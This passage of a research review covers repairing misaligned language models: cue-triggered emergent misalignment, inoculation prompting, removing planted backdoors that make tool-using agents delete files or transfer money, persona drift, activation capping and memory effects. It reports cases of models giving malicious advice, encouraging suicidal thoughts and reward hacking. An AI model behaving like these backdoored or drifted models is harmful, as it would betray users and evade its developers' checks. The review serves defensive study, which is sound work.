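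A cue also makes the prompt longer, which could itself explain why the misbehaviour returns. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that lengthening the questions in the standard test substantially changes the measured misalignment in two Qwen2.5 models. Mai and Kaczér's control sentences about everyday subjects help to rule out this explanation. In the models trained with ordinary good examples, these sentences gave misalignment rates of only 1.1% for security and 1.7% for law. The rate for medicine was 11.7%, about twice the rate without an added sentence, so length or the mere presence of a preamble may account for a small part of the effect there.

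This method prevents the association from forming but leaves the narrow bad behaviour intact. When asked directly for advice in the three fields, the protected models still gave misaligned answers at least 93% of the time. This was intended, because the bad advice again stands in for a skill worth keeping. For repair, the result mainly suggests that the good data should pair the old context with good answers. Epifano's corrected answers to the original medical questions do this, unlike general chat.

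The spurious-correlation account is incomplete, because a model can tie misbehaviour to a cue without seeing any good examples. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, every training example contained bad medical advice, and every prompt included an instruction to put the reply between two tags. After this training, three models from different companies gave misaligned answers to 12.2–22.8% of the usual questions with the instruction, and to at most 1.0% without it. Presumably they already behaved well on prompts without the instruction, and the training did little to change that.

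The separation was weaker for financial advice, where 6–16% of answers were misaligned even without the instruction. One model still gave misaligned answers under two rewordings of the instruction, at rates of 11.2% and 10.0% compared with 21.8% for the original wording, so the model was responding to more than the exact string. Testers may therefore not need to guess a cue word for word.

The same study trained a model to begin its replies with "it looks like a duck". Instructing the model to begin with "it quacks like a duck" produced more misalignment than the original phrase, 23.8% against 17.5%, which the study interprets as generalisation to the idea of ducks. But every rate in this experiment is a multiple of 1.25%, which suggests 80 answers per phrase and a difference of only about five answers. The result shows that related phrases can also trigger misalignment, but the difference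 is too small to show that one is more effective than another.

### A cue left by good data

The repair data can introduce a cue as well. In a small follow-up posted on LessWrong, the author tried to reproduce these findings in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As a control, the author trained the undamaged model on 10,000 of the good chats that Dubiński and colleagues had used. Across three training runs, about 5% of the control's answers were misaligned when the prompt included the sentence "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", and 1–2% when it did not. The original model gave no misaligned answers either way.

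Qwen's chat template inserts that sentence by default when the developer gives no other instructions, so it appeared in all 10,000 training examples without the author noticing. It was also present in the first tests, so these ordinary tests included the cue.

The result warrants caution. Nearly all of the effect came from 18 practical questions that the author wrote, such as whether to borrow on a credit card to buy a falling share. On the usual eight questions, the sentence changed the average rate by only 0.04 percentage points. The sentence also reduced the share of coherent answers from 97% to 83%. The model may have become worse at giving advice without becoming malicious, and a judge could still score the bad advice as misaligned.

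Some of the chats also contain earlier replies of doubtful quality, which may have taught the model something harmful. The experiment is still a good reason to train a control on the repair data alone, and to ask the ordinary questions with and without any text that appeared in every training example.

### Inoculation prompting

Some researchers try to prevent the damage by attaching a cue on purpose. In inoculation prompting, the developer gives every harmful training example an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and removes the instruction when the model goes into use. According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the instruction makes the model behave more like the training answers, so training doesn't have to change its general behaviour as much. The paper acknowledges that the model might learn to show the trait only when a trigger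 is present.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the malicious instruction and then tried other instructions. Some harmless ones, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", produced misaligned answers. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code. Misbehaviour under the malicious instruction itself is weaker evidence of hidden damage, because an undamaged model may also obey an instruction that asks for malice.

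Their experiment with the Hitler dataset shows why such comparisons need a control. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers when the odd formatting instruction was present. Training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" mostly prevented this, but putting that roleplaying instruction back in the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. In the models without inoculation, the same roleplaying instruction reduced the rate to zero, so the inoculation must have created this trigger.

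The related instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" also made some inoculated models call themselves Hitler, but this result is less clear. The instruction also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models that had never been inoculated, so at least part of its effect has a cause other than the inoculation.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* argues more generally that a good result from inoculation may partly reflect the difference between the training and test prompts, since inoculation removes an instruction before testing.

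Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a way to predict which instructions will bring the behaviour back. They measured the internal state $h(q,t)$ just before the model answers question $q$ under instruction $t$. They then compared it with $\mu$, the average state over the inoculated training examples:

$$a_t = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(h(q,t),\, \mu\big)$$

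Here $Q$ is a set of questions not used to measure behaviour, and the cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, this score had rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 with the misalignment rate, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity between the texts of the instructions. In a second experiment, where inoculation had suppressed a habit of writing in capitals, internal similarity did well but textual similarity was useless.

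Some of that correlation is probably unsurprising, because the list of instructions included direct requests for bad advice, which are likely to resemble the malicious instruction internally and to cause misbehaviour in any model. Kwon and colleagues also note that they have only a correlation. The capitals experiment is more persuasive because the wording predicted nothing there. The method needs examples from the harmful training, so it could help a developer who has them but not someone who only downloaded the model.

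Inoculation is still useful in practice. Anthropic reported that it reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in the company's reinforcement learning, and Anthropic uses it in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that inoculation leaves weaker cues in reinforcement learning partly because the model learns from its own answers. When they trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong trivia answers under an inoculation instruction, restoring the instruction produced 11.6% misaligned answers if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and 21.6% if another model had. The harmless variants of the instruction they tried had no effect when GPT-4.1 had written the answers. Training on a model's own answers did not help in every model.

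Removing the cue from the developer's own product may work better than relying on nobody typing it. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the instruction with a LoRA adapter that already has the bad trait. They freeze it, train a second adapter on the task, and then discard the first. In three experiments where inoculation prompting left unexpected triggers, the simplest version of this method left none that they could find. It also retained less of the desired behaviour, and versions designed to retain more brought some of the triggers back. Tagade and colleagues instead added self-report examples to inoculated training, and found that less misalignment spread to related instructions in GPT-4.1.

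### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Someone repairing a model with a planted backdoor may have no harmful data to inspect. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in agents built on Qwen3-8B that use tools to manage files, email and bank accounts. (This is a different team from the one that studied relapse after repeated harmful training.) When a trigger is present, such as a particular location or a request in a particular language, a compromised agent also carries out the attacker's action, for example deleting files or transferring money.

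The defence starts by training a second backdoor into the agent, with a new trigger and a new action chosen by the defender. The defender then trains the agent to unlearn it, using examples in which the new trigger is present and the agent behaves properly. The defender hopes that these two rounds of training also disrupt the unknown backdoor. To keep the test realistic, the researchers used only pairs of backdoors that had different triggers and different actions.

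In 15 of the 115 experiments, the second backdoor did not take hold. The table shows how adding it affected the original backdoor in the other 100, before any unlearning.

| State of the original backdoor | Experiments | What the original trigger did |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The original action almost never followed |
| Rerouted | 19 | The agent still announced the trigger but no longer performed the original action |
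| Partly preserved | 10 | The backdoor was weaker but still detectable |
| Persistent | 15 | The original action still followed at least half the time |

So the first step erased 56% of the original backdoors in the experiments where it could have worked. A defender who stopped there would have repaired the agent poorly and might have left it with two backdoors. "Rerouted" also describes some cases better than others, since the old trigger produced the new harmful action at least half the time in only 8 of those 19 experiments. Some of the erased backdoors had the opposite problem, in that their old triggers no longer caused an announcement but did produce the new action.

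The old trigger's effect never persisted when the two triggers were of the same type, for example two languages. The old trigger either stopped working or began to produce the new trigger's effect. A possible simple explanation is that triggers of the same type share part of their internal route to an action, so training on the second also changes what the first does. A defender doesn't know the hidden trigger's type, but could in principle repeat the procedure with several types.

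The second step, unlearning the known backdoor, was much more effective. Huang, Puri and colleagues report that it removed almost all the original backdoors that had survived. In their detailed results, the rate of the original action fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs that taught the agent simply to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 runs that taught it to acknowledge the known trigger and decline the harmful action. These runs over-represent backdoors that the first step had already weakened, so the success rate against a fully intact one may be lower.

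The researchers also planted two to four backdoors in the same agent and then unlearned one of them, as if the defender had discovered its trigger. This cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors they checked. Because eight remained, a defender who finds and removes one trigger cannot assume the agent is clean. In a separate test, where the defender knew none of the original triggers and unlearned only a newly added backdoor, 19 of 21 original backdoors fell below the 5% threshold.

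The simpler kind of unlearning lowered success on normal tasks by only four percentage points on average. All the evidence comes from one small model in one simulated environment. An earlier study of "sleeper agents", from 2024, had more pessimistic results. As Huang, Puri and colleagues describe it, the study found that some triggered behaviours can survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its triggers better.

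### What a repairer has to know

Knowing the cue makes testing enormously easier. Suppose it appears in a share $c$ of prompts. The overall misalignment rate is then

$$m = c\,m_{\text{cue}} + (1-c)\,m_{\text{ordinary}}$$

In a hypothetical example, a cue appears in one prompt in a thousand, and the model misbehaves on 22% of prompts with the cue and on none without it. It therefore misbehaves on 0.022% of all prompts. A tester drawing prompts at random would need about 13,600 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one, compared with 13 for a tester who knew the cue and used it in every prompt.

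When nobody planted the cue deliberately, the harmful dataset is the best guide to finding it. A developer who still has the dataset can look for features that the bad examples share, such as their topic, format or standing instructions, then test the repaired model on prompts with those features and train it on good answers that contain them. Reworded cues often trigger the misbehaviour too, so an approximate guess may be enough. Guessing is harder for someone who has only the finished model, because the cue could look as arbitrary as the fish recipes.

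An attacker's trigger may have no connection with anything the defender can see, and a well-made one rarely fires by accident, so it helps that the two-step defence doesn't require finding it. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the repair worked. Huang, Puri and colleagues could sort their results into four outcomes only because they had planted the original backdoors themselves. Stitching in the original model's internal states also doesn't require the trigger, but it needs a clean original checkpoint.

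Like the two-step defence, training on general chat relies on side effects to remove a response it doesn't target. In GPT-4o, training on 10,000 examples removed all but a small part of the response. Nobody has shown that adding an artificial cue and then unlearning it would also remove an accidental cue, but the idea seems worth testing.

### Recognising a cue without acting on it

A cue can stop causing harm even if the model still recognises it. Repair examples that show good behaviour in the presence of a cue discourage the harmful response, but they don't train the model to stop representing the cue. Losing that representation would often be undesirable, because a model has to recognise French to answer a French user and Python to write a program. Similarly, fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals while the model still recognises that a request is harmful.

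Huang, Puri and colleagues could measure the two parts separately because they had trained their agents to announce each trigger with a fixed phrase before acting. If $T$ is the presence of the trigger, they compared

$$P(\text{phrase} \mid T) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{harmful action} \mid T)$$

After the unlearning that taught agents to acknowledge the known trigger and decline, three models announced the trigger every time and almost never performed the action. By itself this is weak evidence, because the training examples taught exactly that combination. The rerouted backdoors are better evidence, because those agents kept announcing the original trigger but stopped performing its action without being trained to do so.

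The phrase is still an imperfect measure of recognition. An agent could stop saying it but continue to represent the trigger internally, or it could say it out of habit after a similar trigger. A real attacker would also have no reason to include the phrase.

The researchers therefore looked inside one repaired agent with a method called the Jacobian lens. Like the logit lens, it estimates which tokens an intermediate state favours, but it also takes account of how the later layers usually transform that state:

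$$\text{token scores} = W_U\, \bar J_\ell\, h_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, $\bar J_\ell$ is the average effect of a small change in that state on the final state, and $W_U$ turns the final state into token scores. Before the repair, words related to the trigger dominated the later layers when the trigger was present. After the repair, the agent answered the same input normally, but some of those words were still among the ten highest-scoring tokens at intermediate layers. Huang, Puri and colleagues interpret these remaining words as traces of trigger awareness.

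That interpretation goes somewhat beyond the evidence. In the unrepaired agent, trigger-related words were also prominent on an input without the trigger, until the final layer. The words may therefore reflect a general tendency to announce a trigger, learned from training in which half the examples contained one, rather than recognition of this particular trigger. The researchers also estimated $\bar J_\ell$ from the backdoor and repair data instead of ordinary text, which could make such words more prominent. Comparing the repaired agent's states with and without the trigger would distinguish between these explanations.

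If the repaired agent still recognises the trigger, a little further training could reconnect that recognition to a harmful action. Rerouting shows that later training can attach an old trigger to a new action, at least when the two triggers are similar. A repairer could measure this risk with the same kind of relapse test as for emergent misalignment, by training copies of the repaired agent and of a clean one on the same triggered examples and comparing how quickly they learn the harmful action.

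## Drift within a conversation and return to the default persona

Persona drift involves no training. A model's answer $y$ to a message $x$ depends on its weights $\theta$ and on the context $c$, which is all the text before the message:

$$y \sim p_\theta(y \mid c, x)$$

Harmful fine-tuning changes the weights $\theta$, whereas drift changes only the context $c$. In principle this makes drift the easiest loss of intended behaviour to reverse, because starting a new conversation discards the old context. But it also discards whatever the user and the model had worked out together, much as reloading the original checkpoint discards a new skill learned in fine-tuning. Restoring the assistant persona while keeping the earlier text would often be more useful.

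One explanation for drift is that the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of the context, has less influence as the conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that an earlier study found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes the system prompt's fading influence as the suggested cause. It adds that models learn to favour agreeable answers, which may pull them further from an assigned role. Fading instructions can't be the whole explanation, though, because Lu and colleagues observed drift in models with no system prompt.

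### Finding the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 characters, from consultants and editors to ghosts and hive minds, with five prompts for each telling the model to play it. They asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per character. A judge model removed the answers that were out of character. The researchers then averaged the model's middle-layer state over all the tokens of the remaining answers to get one vector per character, or two if the model sometimes played the character fully and sometimes only partly.

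They next looked for the directions along which these vectors varied most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. The first was very similar in all three models, with consultants and reviewers near one end and bards and ghosts near the other. They located the default assistant by asking the same questions with a neutral prompt or none. On a scale where the two most extreme characters are at 0 and 1, the assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first direction, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine.

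The Assistant Axis is a simpler version of that first direction. It is the assistant's average state minus the average over the $K$ vectors for fully played characters:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar h_k$$

With $v$ scaled to length 1, the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ gives the position of any internal state $h$ on the axis. A high value means the model is close to its default persona.

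Much of the axis seems to predate post-training. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models toward the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants or other helpful people, and less often as having a religious purpose. The character vectors in Gemma's base model were nearly identical to those in its assistant version, but this is weaker evidence, because the base model's vectors came from processing answers that the assistant version had written. A model at the assistant end may therefore draw partly on helpful characters from pre-training.

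### Which conversations cause drift

The researchers had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end in coding conversations and mostly stayed there in writing conversations. All three tested models moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted furthest in philosophy, and Gemma also drifted somewhat when the user asked for writing in a particular voice.

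Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits tended to keep a model in its default persona, while users who disclosed painful feelings or pressed it to describe its own experience tended to move it away. Lu and colleagues could explain 53–77% of the variation in the model's next position on the axis from the content of the user's message alone, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message. If so, a change of subject might be enough to return the model to its default persona. But messages in one conversation usually share a subject, so earlier messages could matter more than this analysis suggests.

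Moving away from the assistant persona is not harmful in itself. To measure how it relates to harmful answers, the researchers created 2,750 opening exchanges in which the model played various characters, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The model's position after the opening exchange correlated with its rate of harmful answers at 0.39–0.52, explaining roughly 15–27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

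### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues' intervention, activation capping, keeps the model's state from falling below a chosen point $\tau$ on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

If $\tau$ is 5 and the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds $3v$ and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is already 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering instead shifts every state by the same amount, including those that need no correction. The researchers set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of projections in their collection of 912,000 answers. They applied the cap at every token in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

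The researchers tested capping on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a harmful character. It reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three models, so at least a quarter of the answers were still harmful with capping. The researchers chose which layers to cap and where to set the cap by comparing results on these same tests, so the trade-off between reducing harm and preserving performance may be slightly worse on new ones.

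The evidence on drift itself comes from a few replayed conversations. In one, a user believed they were awakening an AI, and their family was worried. Qwen told the user they were "touching the edges of something real", but with capping it answered the same messages more cautiously. In another, Llama came to encourage suicidal thoughts, while the capped version recognised the danger and suggested contact with other people. These examples are encouraging and show that capping can prevent drift. But the cap was active from the first turn, so they don't show whether switching it on halfway through would bring back a model that had already drifted.

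### Persona vectors

The axis measures only distance from the assistant, whereas a persona vector tracks a particular trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Lu and colleagues built on it. To find the vector for a trait such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts, the researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtract one average internal state from the other:

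$$v_{\text{trait}} = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

Projecting each reply onto this vector tracks the trait during a conversation. Comparing projections from before and after fine-tuning shows how far training has moved the model along it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to work. Some fine-tuning in effect adds a nearly constant vector to the model's internal state, and if that vector points along a persona direction, the training is equivalent to steering.

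Chen and colleagues found that changes in all three traits after fine-tuning, including unintended ones, correlated strongly with movement along the matching vectors. They had built many of the training sets to produce these traits, and the resulting large differences in the traits make a strong correlation easier to obtain.

A harder test was to predict the change before training. For each training example, the researchers measured how far its answer differed, along the vector, from the model's own answer to the same prompt. When they selected examples from a large collection of real conversations, training on those with the highest scores increased the trait compared with training on random examples, and training on those with the lowest scores usually reduced it. This worked even after another model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait, so the vectors can help find risks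 that an ordinary content filter misses.

The vectors can also reverse or prevent a change. Subtracting one while the fine-tuned model answered reduced the unwanted trait but also lowered general ability. Adding it while the model was being trained, so that training pushed it less towards the trait, prevented much of the change with little loss of ability.

Monitoring with persona vectors can only detect traits that someone thought to look for. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard method fails to extract vectors for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model can work instead. The paper leaves open whether a full set of trait vectors still works after fine-tuning. Aneja and colleagues found that the original model's directions still controlled damaged models, which suggests that much of the set can.

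### Recovery in the same conversation

A model has recovered within a conversation if it answers as it would in a new conversation, even with the earlier text still in its context. This should also be true of its answers to harmful requests, and it should remain true when the user returns to the subject that caused the drift. Existing experiments each test part of this definition.

In one example, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it began giving unethical advice. After several ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, Qwen's position on the axis returned to the assistant's normal range. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but when next asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs. Ordinary questions can therefore partly restore the assistant, but a position in the normal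 range did not guarantee a refusal.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, tested recovery on a larger scale, in long coding sessions. They copied a session at various points and asked the copy questions such as which programming language it liked best. A judge scored each answer from 0, for a plainly personal answer, to 3, for the cautious style of a standard assistant. The drift gap is the average score after meaningless filler text of the same length minus the score after the real session:

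$$\Delta = \bar J_{\text{filler}} - \bar J_{\text{session}}$$

Of 23 models given the same session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps models in their default persona, but these sessions were far longer and the measure was different. A model can say it loves Python without becoming harmful. The size of the gap also depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, tested on 57 sessions, the average gap ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 across five judges. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

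Compaction, which coding tools often use to shorten a long session, replaces the older parts with a summary. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by only −0.03 on average, so compaction did not work like a partial restart. Ding and colleagues got a much larger effect by inserting a reminder of about 78 tokens, stating that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and giving an example of a terse answer. The table compares this reminder with other insertions in Sonnet 5.

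| Inserted text | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Unrelated exchanges in the same format | 1.90–2.16 |
| Reminder with an example | 2.91 |
| Reminder without the example, given before the session and again just before the question | 2.99 |

The unrelated exchanges also raised the score, so any fresh, orderly exchange seems to move the model partway back to its default persona. The reminder's effect lasted. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score was still at its maximum after 20 further coding exchanges.

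This is weak evidence of recovery, however, because a model that has just read in the reminder that it has no aesthetic preferences will probably not name its favourite language. Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.47 after filler, 0.83 after the session and 3.00 with the reminder. That is a recovered fraction of about 3.4, where 1 would mean a full return to the filler score. A fairer test would use a reminder that doesn't mention preferences, and would measure behaviour that the reminder doesn't describe.

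Ding and colleagues also tried to reverse the drift in Qwen 3 32B by steering it back along the Assistant Axis. The projection recovered, but the behaviour score fell by 0.24. This is another sign that a model's position on the axis can recover without its visible style recovering too. However, the test covered only four steering strengths at one layer, and Lu and colleagues needed to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect.

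A model can also resume normal conversation without regaining its earlier persona. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied an always-on agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 and given the persona "Paul". Because of a software fault, the agent kept its conversation history but stopped receiving the system prompt that defined Paul. After one or more automated check-ins, 37 of 40 such sessions went wrong, often with the agent treating Paul as someone else. None of the 20 sessions with the system prompt went wrong.

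When the user objected, 13 of the 37 agents went back to chatting normally. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had apparently recovered who was speaking. Only one still answered as Paul, whereas all 17 controls did. Most of the others called themselves Claude. Restoring the system prompt midway brought back the Paul persona in all five conversations where Fraile Navarro tried it.

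Paul was an assigned character, so these agents had moved toward the developer's default persona. This result fits Lu and colleagues' view that models tend to return to the default. It also means that a pleasant, relevant reply is poor evidence of which persona is active. None of these three studies returned a recovered model to the kind of conversation that had caused the drift, so it is unknown whether the model would drift faster the second time.

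### When memory carries the old text forward

A new conversation gives the model a fresh start only if its context contains nothing from earlier conversations. Many assistants now save notes about a user and insert them into the system prompt of later conversations, so the context begins with material from earlier sessions even though the weights are unchanged.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how such notes affect 18 models. In 200 test cases, the notes described the user's beliefs or identity and the question called for an objective answer. The median model gave in to the user's views in 97% of these cases. In another 200, the notes were about one part of the user's life and were irrelevant to the question, which was about another part. The notes distorted the median model's answer in 53% of those. These rates don't measure how often this happens in everyday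 use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail.

Harmless stored notes can also weaken refusals. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes cases in which a stored fact about the user made a harmful request look legitimate. Stored content can also come from sources other than the user. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) found that an agent's routine saving could carry unwanted outside material into a new session.

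These studies concern facts and outside content, and they do not measure whether notes saved during a drifted conversation bring the drifted persona back, though this seems plausible. If Qwen had saved a note that a user was pioneering a new kind of mind, the next conversation would begin with that belief in place. Researchers could test this by starting new conversations with and without the saved notes and comparing the model's answers and its position on the axis. Until they do, it is safer for a user who wants a real restart to turn memory off or delete the notes from the old conversation.

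## The comparison with dreaming

Some people compare a language model's odd or harmful output to a dream, a temporary state after which the usual character returns. If a damaged model is like that, its intended behaviour is intact and does not need to be taught again. Others make the comparison because dreaming might protect or restore what the brain has learned. A similar process in a model might bring back lost behaviour without new examples.

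### Harmful output as a dream

The LessWrong post *Do LLMs sometime simulate something akin to a dream?* notes that people in dreams can act out of character and remember events that never happened, yet still experience the dream as themselves. It suggests that a model continuing a story from an imaginary character's point of view might briefly create a similar person, who disappears when the task ends. The post is about whether that person would be sentient, and it doesn't discuss misbehaviour or propose a test. One reader objected that people dream when their minds are idle, not in response to queries, and the author did not really answer this.

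Another reader pointed out that a waking person has roughly one personality, while a base model can imitate anyone. This is a deeper problem for the comparison, which assumes a waking self that the dreamer returns to. According to Marks and colleagues, the assistant is also a character that the model simulates, and it is the default only because of post-training. Further training can change that default, whereas an ordinary dream doesn't change the dreamer's waking personality.

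A glitch in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 provided better examples for the comparison. If a prompt ended as though more text were coming, such as with "see the below" and a dash, the model often invented a continuation. *What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) describes several hundred of these continuations, including a journal's rejection of a study Nicholls had never run and a plan to "burn Anthropic to the ground" that ended with "That's not mine." Nicholls compares the worst of them to nightmares, which can be upsetting without revealing a hidden wish for what happens in them. He found no stable malicious character. The speaker or mood changed with each new answer to the same prompt, and answers often became safer as they went on.

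Nicholls calls his investigation exploratory. The model could read saved notes about his research on AI and delusions, which probably explains many of the themes. A blog, Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), studied the glitch more systematically over 1,369 calls to the model. The post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* gives a simpler explanation, that the model was completing an unfinished prompt as a base model would. This fits the post's observation that the model attributed the strange text to the user when asked about it afterwards. Pollak prefers a comparison with the loss of ego boundaries under psychedelics. None of these writers tests the dream comparison against the simpler explanation, and no study seems to have tested it on models misaligned by fine-tuning.

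The comparison with dreaming fits recovery in some cases better than in others. A sleeper wakes without learning anything new. Similarly, after the glitch or persona drift, a new conversation brings the assistant back without any change to its weights, as long as no saved notes carry over from the old conversation. A new conversation doesn't help after harmful fine-tuning. The GPT-4o trained on insecure code can give a malicious answer to the first message of a conversation, and it still can until someone changes its weights or intervenes while it runs.

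Conditional misalignment is a harder case because it looks like a dream from outside. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes seemed to wake up as soon as the subject changed, but its weights were still damaged, and the misbehaviour could return the next time a conversation turned to fishing.

### Forgetting and replay

The idea of dreaming as a repair comes from research on catastrophic forgetting. This is a network's rapid loss of what it learned earlier when it trains on something new (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020, *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*). Brains seem to protect memories partly by reactivating the patterns of activity that represent them. The equivalent in a network is replay, which mixes old examples, stored or generated by a model, into the new training.

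Replay also works in language models. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model learned six tasks in turn. When half of each task's training text came from earlier tasks, the model kept 84.8% of its recall of the first task after five further updates, compared with 19.3% without replay. But replay teaches the old material again, so this result doesn't show how much the network had retained.

Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, tried to recover old tasks without showing the network any old examples. After ordinary training, they put the network into a simulated sleep. Each unit now either fired or stayed silent, and the input was random noise in which a pixel lit up more often if it had been bright on average in all the earlier training images. The weight $w_{ij}$ from unit $i$ to unit $j$ then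 changed according to a local rule with no right answers in it:

$$\Delta w_{ij} \;\begin{cases} > 0 & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ both fire} \\ < 0 & \text{if } j \text{ fires and } i \text{ is silent} \\ = 0 & \text{if } j \text{ is silent} \end{cases}$$

They split ten kinds of image into five tasks of two kinds each, and trained the network on one task after another, with a sleep after each. The table gives the final accuracy on all ten kinds. Without sleep, accuracy was about 20%, because the network recognised only the last two kinds.

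| Training | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 19.5% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| With sleep | 48.5% | 41.7% | 44.6% |
| With 0.75% of the old examples | 79.9% | 55.2% | 39.4% |
| With both | 86.5% | 67.8% | 58.2% |
| All tasks at once | 98.0% | 87.9% | 72.4% |

Sleep closed between a third and a half of the gap between training in sequence and training on everything at once. On two of the three datasets, keeping even a few old examples worked better. Sleep also weakened performance on the newest task. In a test with two groups of bird species, it raised accuracy on the older group from 5% to 63% but lowered accuracy on the newer group from 95% to 45%.

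Tadros and colleagues conclude that information about the old tasks had stayed in the weights. This seems right, because the noise contained only the average brightness of each pixel over all the tasks, which is far too little to teach a network to tell a 0 from a 1. A tiny network trained on four patterns shows how this can happen. After the second task, the correct output for an old pattern still received input, but a new output received stronger input. Sleep weakened the new output's response to the old pattern and did not change the old connections. This resembles the account of benign fine-tuning in which a surviving refusal signal is outweighed by a stronger compliance signal.

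In those experiments the network slept after every task, so sleep was partly preventing damage. *Not Just After One* (Bazhenov, Delanois and Krishnan, 2026) came closer to repairing a damaged model, because the network slept only once, after learning up to five tasks. Each new task had almost wiped out performance on the earlier ones, and sleep restored a significant part of it. Average accuracy fell gradually as the number of tasks grew, but the oldest tasks did not always recover least. Bazhenov and colleagues suggest that recovery depends more on how much the tasks overlap than on how long ago the network learned them.

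Sleep can also undo forgetting in simulations closer to biology. In the brain model of *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?*, simulated sleep after new learning reversed the damage to old memories. Artificial networks may not need a separate sleep phase, though, because the benefit appears to come from replay, whenever it happens. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) ran replay during ordinary training, limited mainly to connections that the current input wasn't using. Final accuracy on handwritten digits was 91.6%, compared with 88.5% for the best version that replayed old examples in an offline "night". Adding a night to the continuous replay raised accuracy by only another 0.8 points.

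### Dreams as corrupted replay

Hoel (2020), in *The Overfitted Brain*, doubts that dreams replay memories. He cites evidence that fewer than 2% of dream reports involve specific remembered events. People who play Tetris for hours dream about it, but their dreams don't replay the games they played. He also sees little reason why replaying a memory offline should improve it, since the sleeper can't check it against what happened and recalling a memory tends to change it.

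Hoel's alternative is the overfitted brain hypothesis. A model is overfitted if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, and the risk is greater when the examples are much alike. Engineers often reduce overfitting by adding noise to the training inputs. Hoel argues that the brain faces the same risk because one day is much like another, and that the strangeness of dreams helps by exposing the brain to input unlike its daily experience. The hypothesis predicts that losing dreams will harm generalisation more than memorisation.

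Zou (2026), in *Can an LLM dream?*, points to a mathematical reason why noise can help. If $f$ is the function a network has learned, $y$ is the right answer for input $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is a little random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each input, then for a network that already fits fairly well

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\right] \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2\,\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2$$

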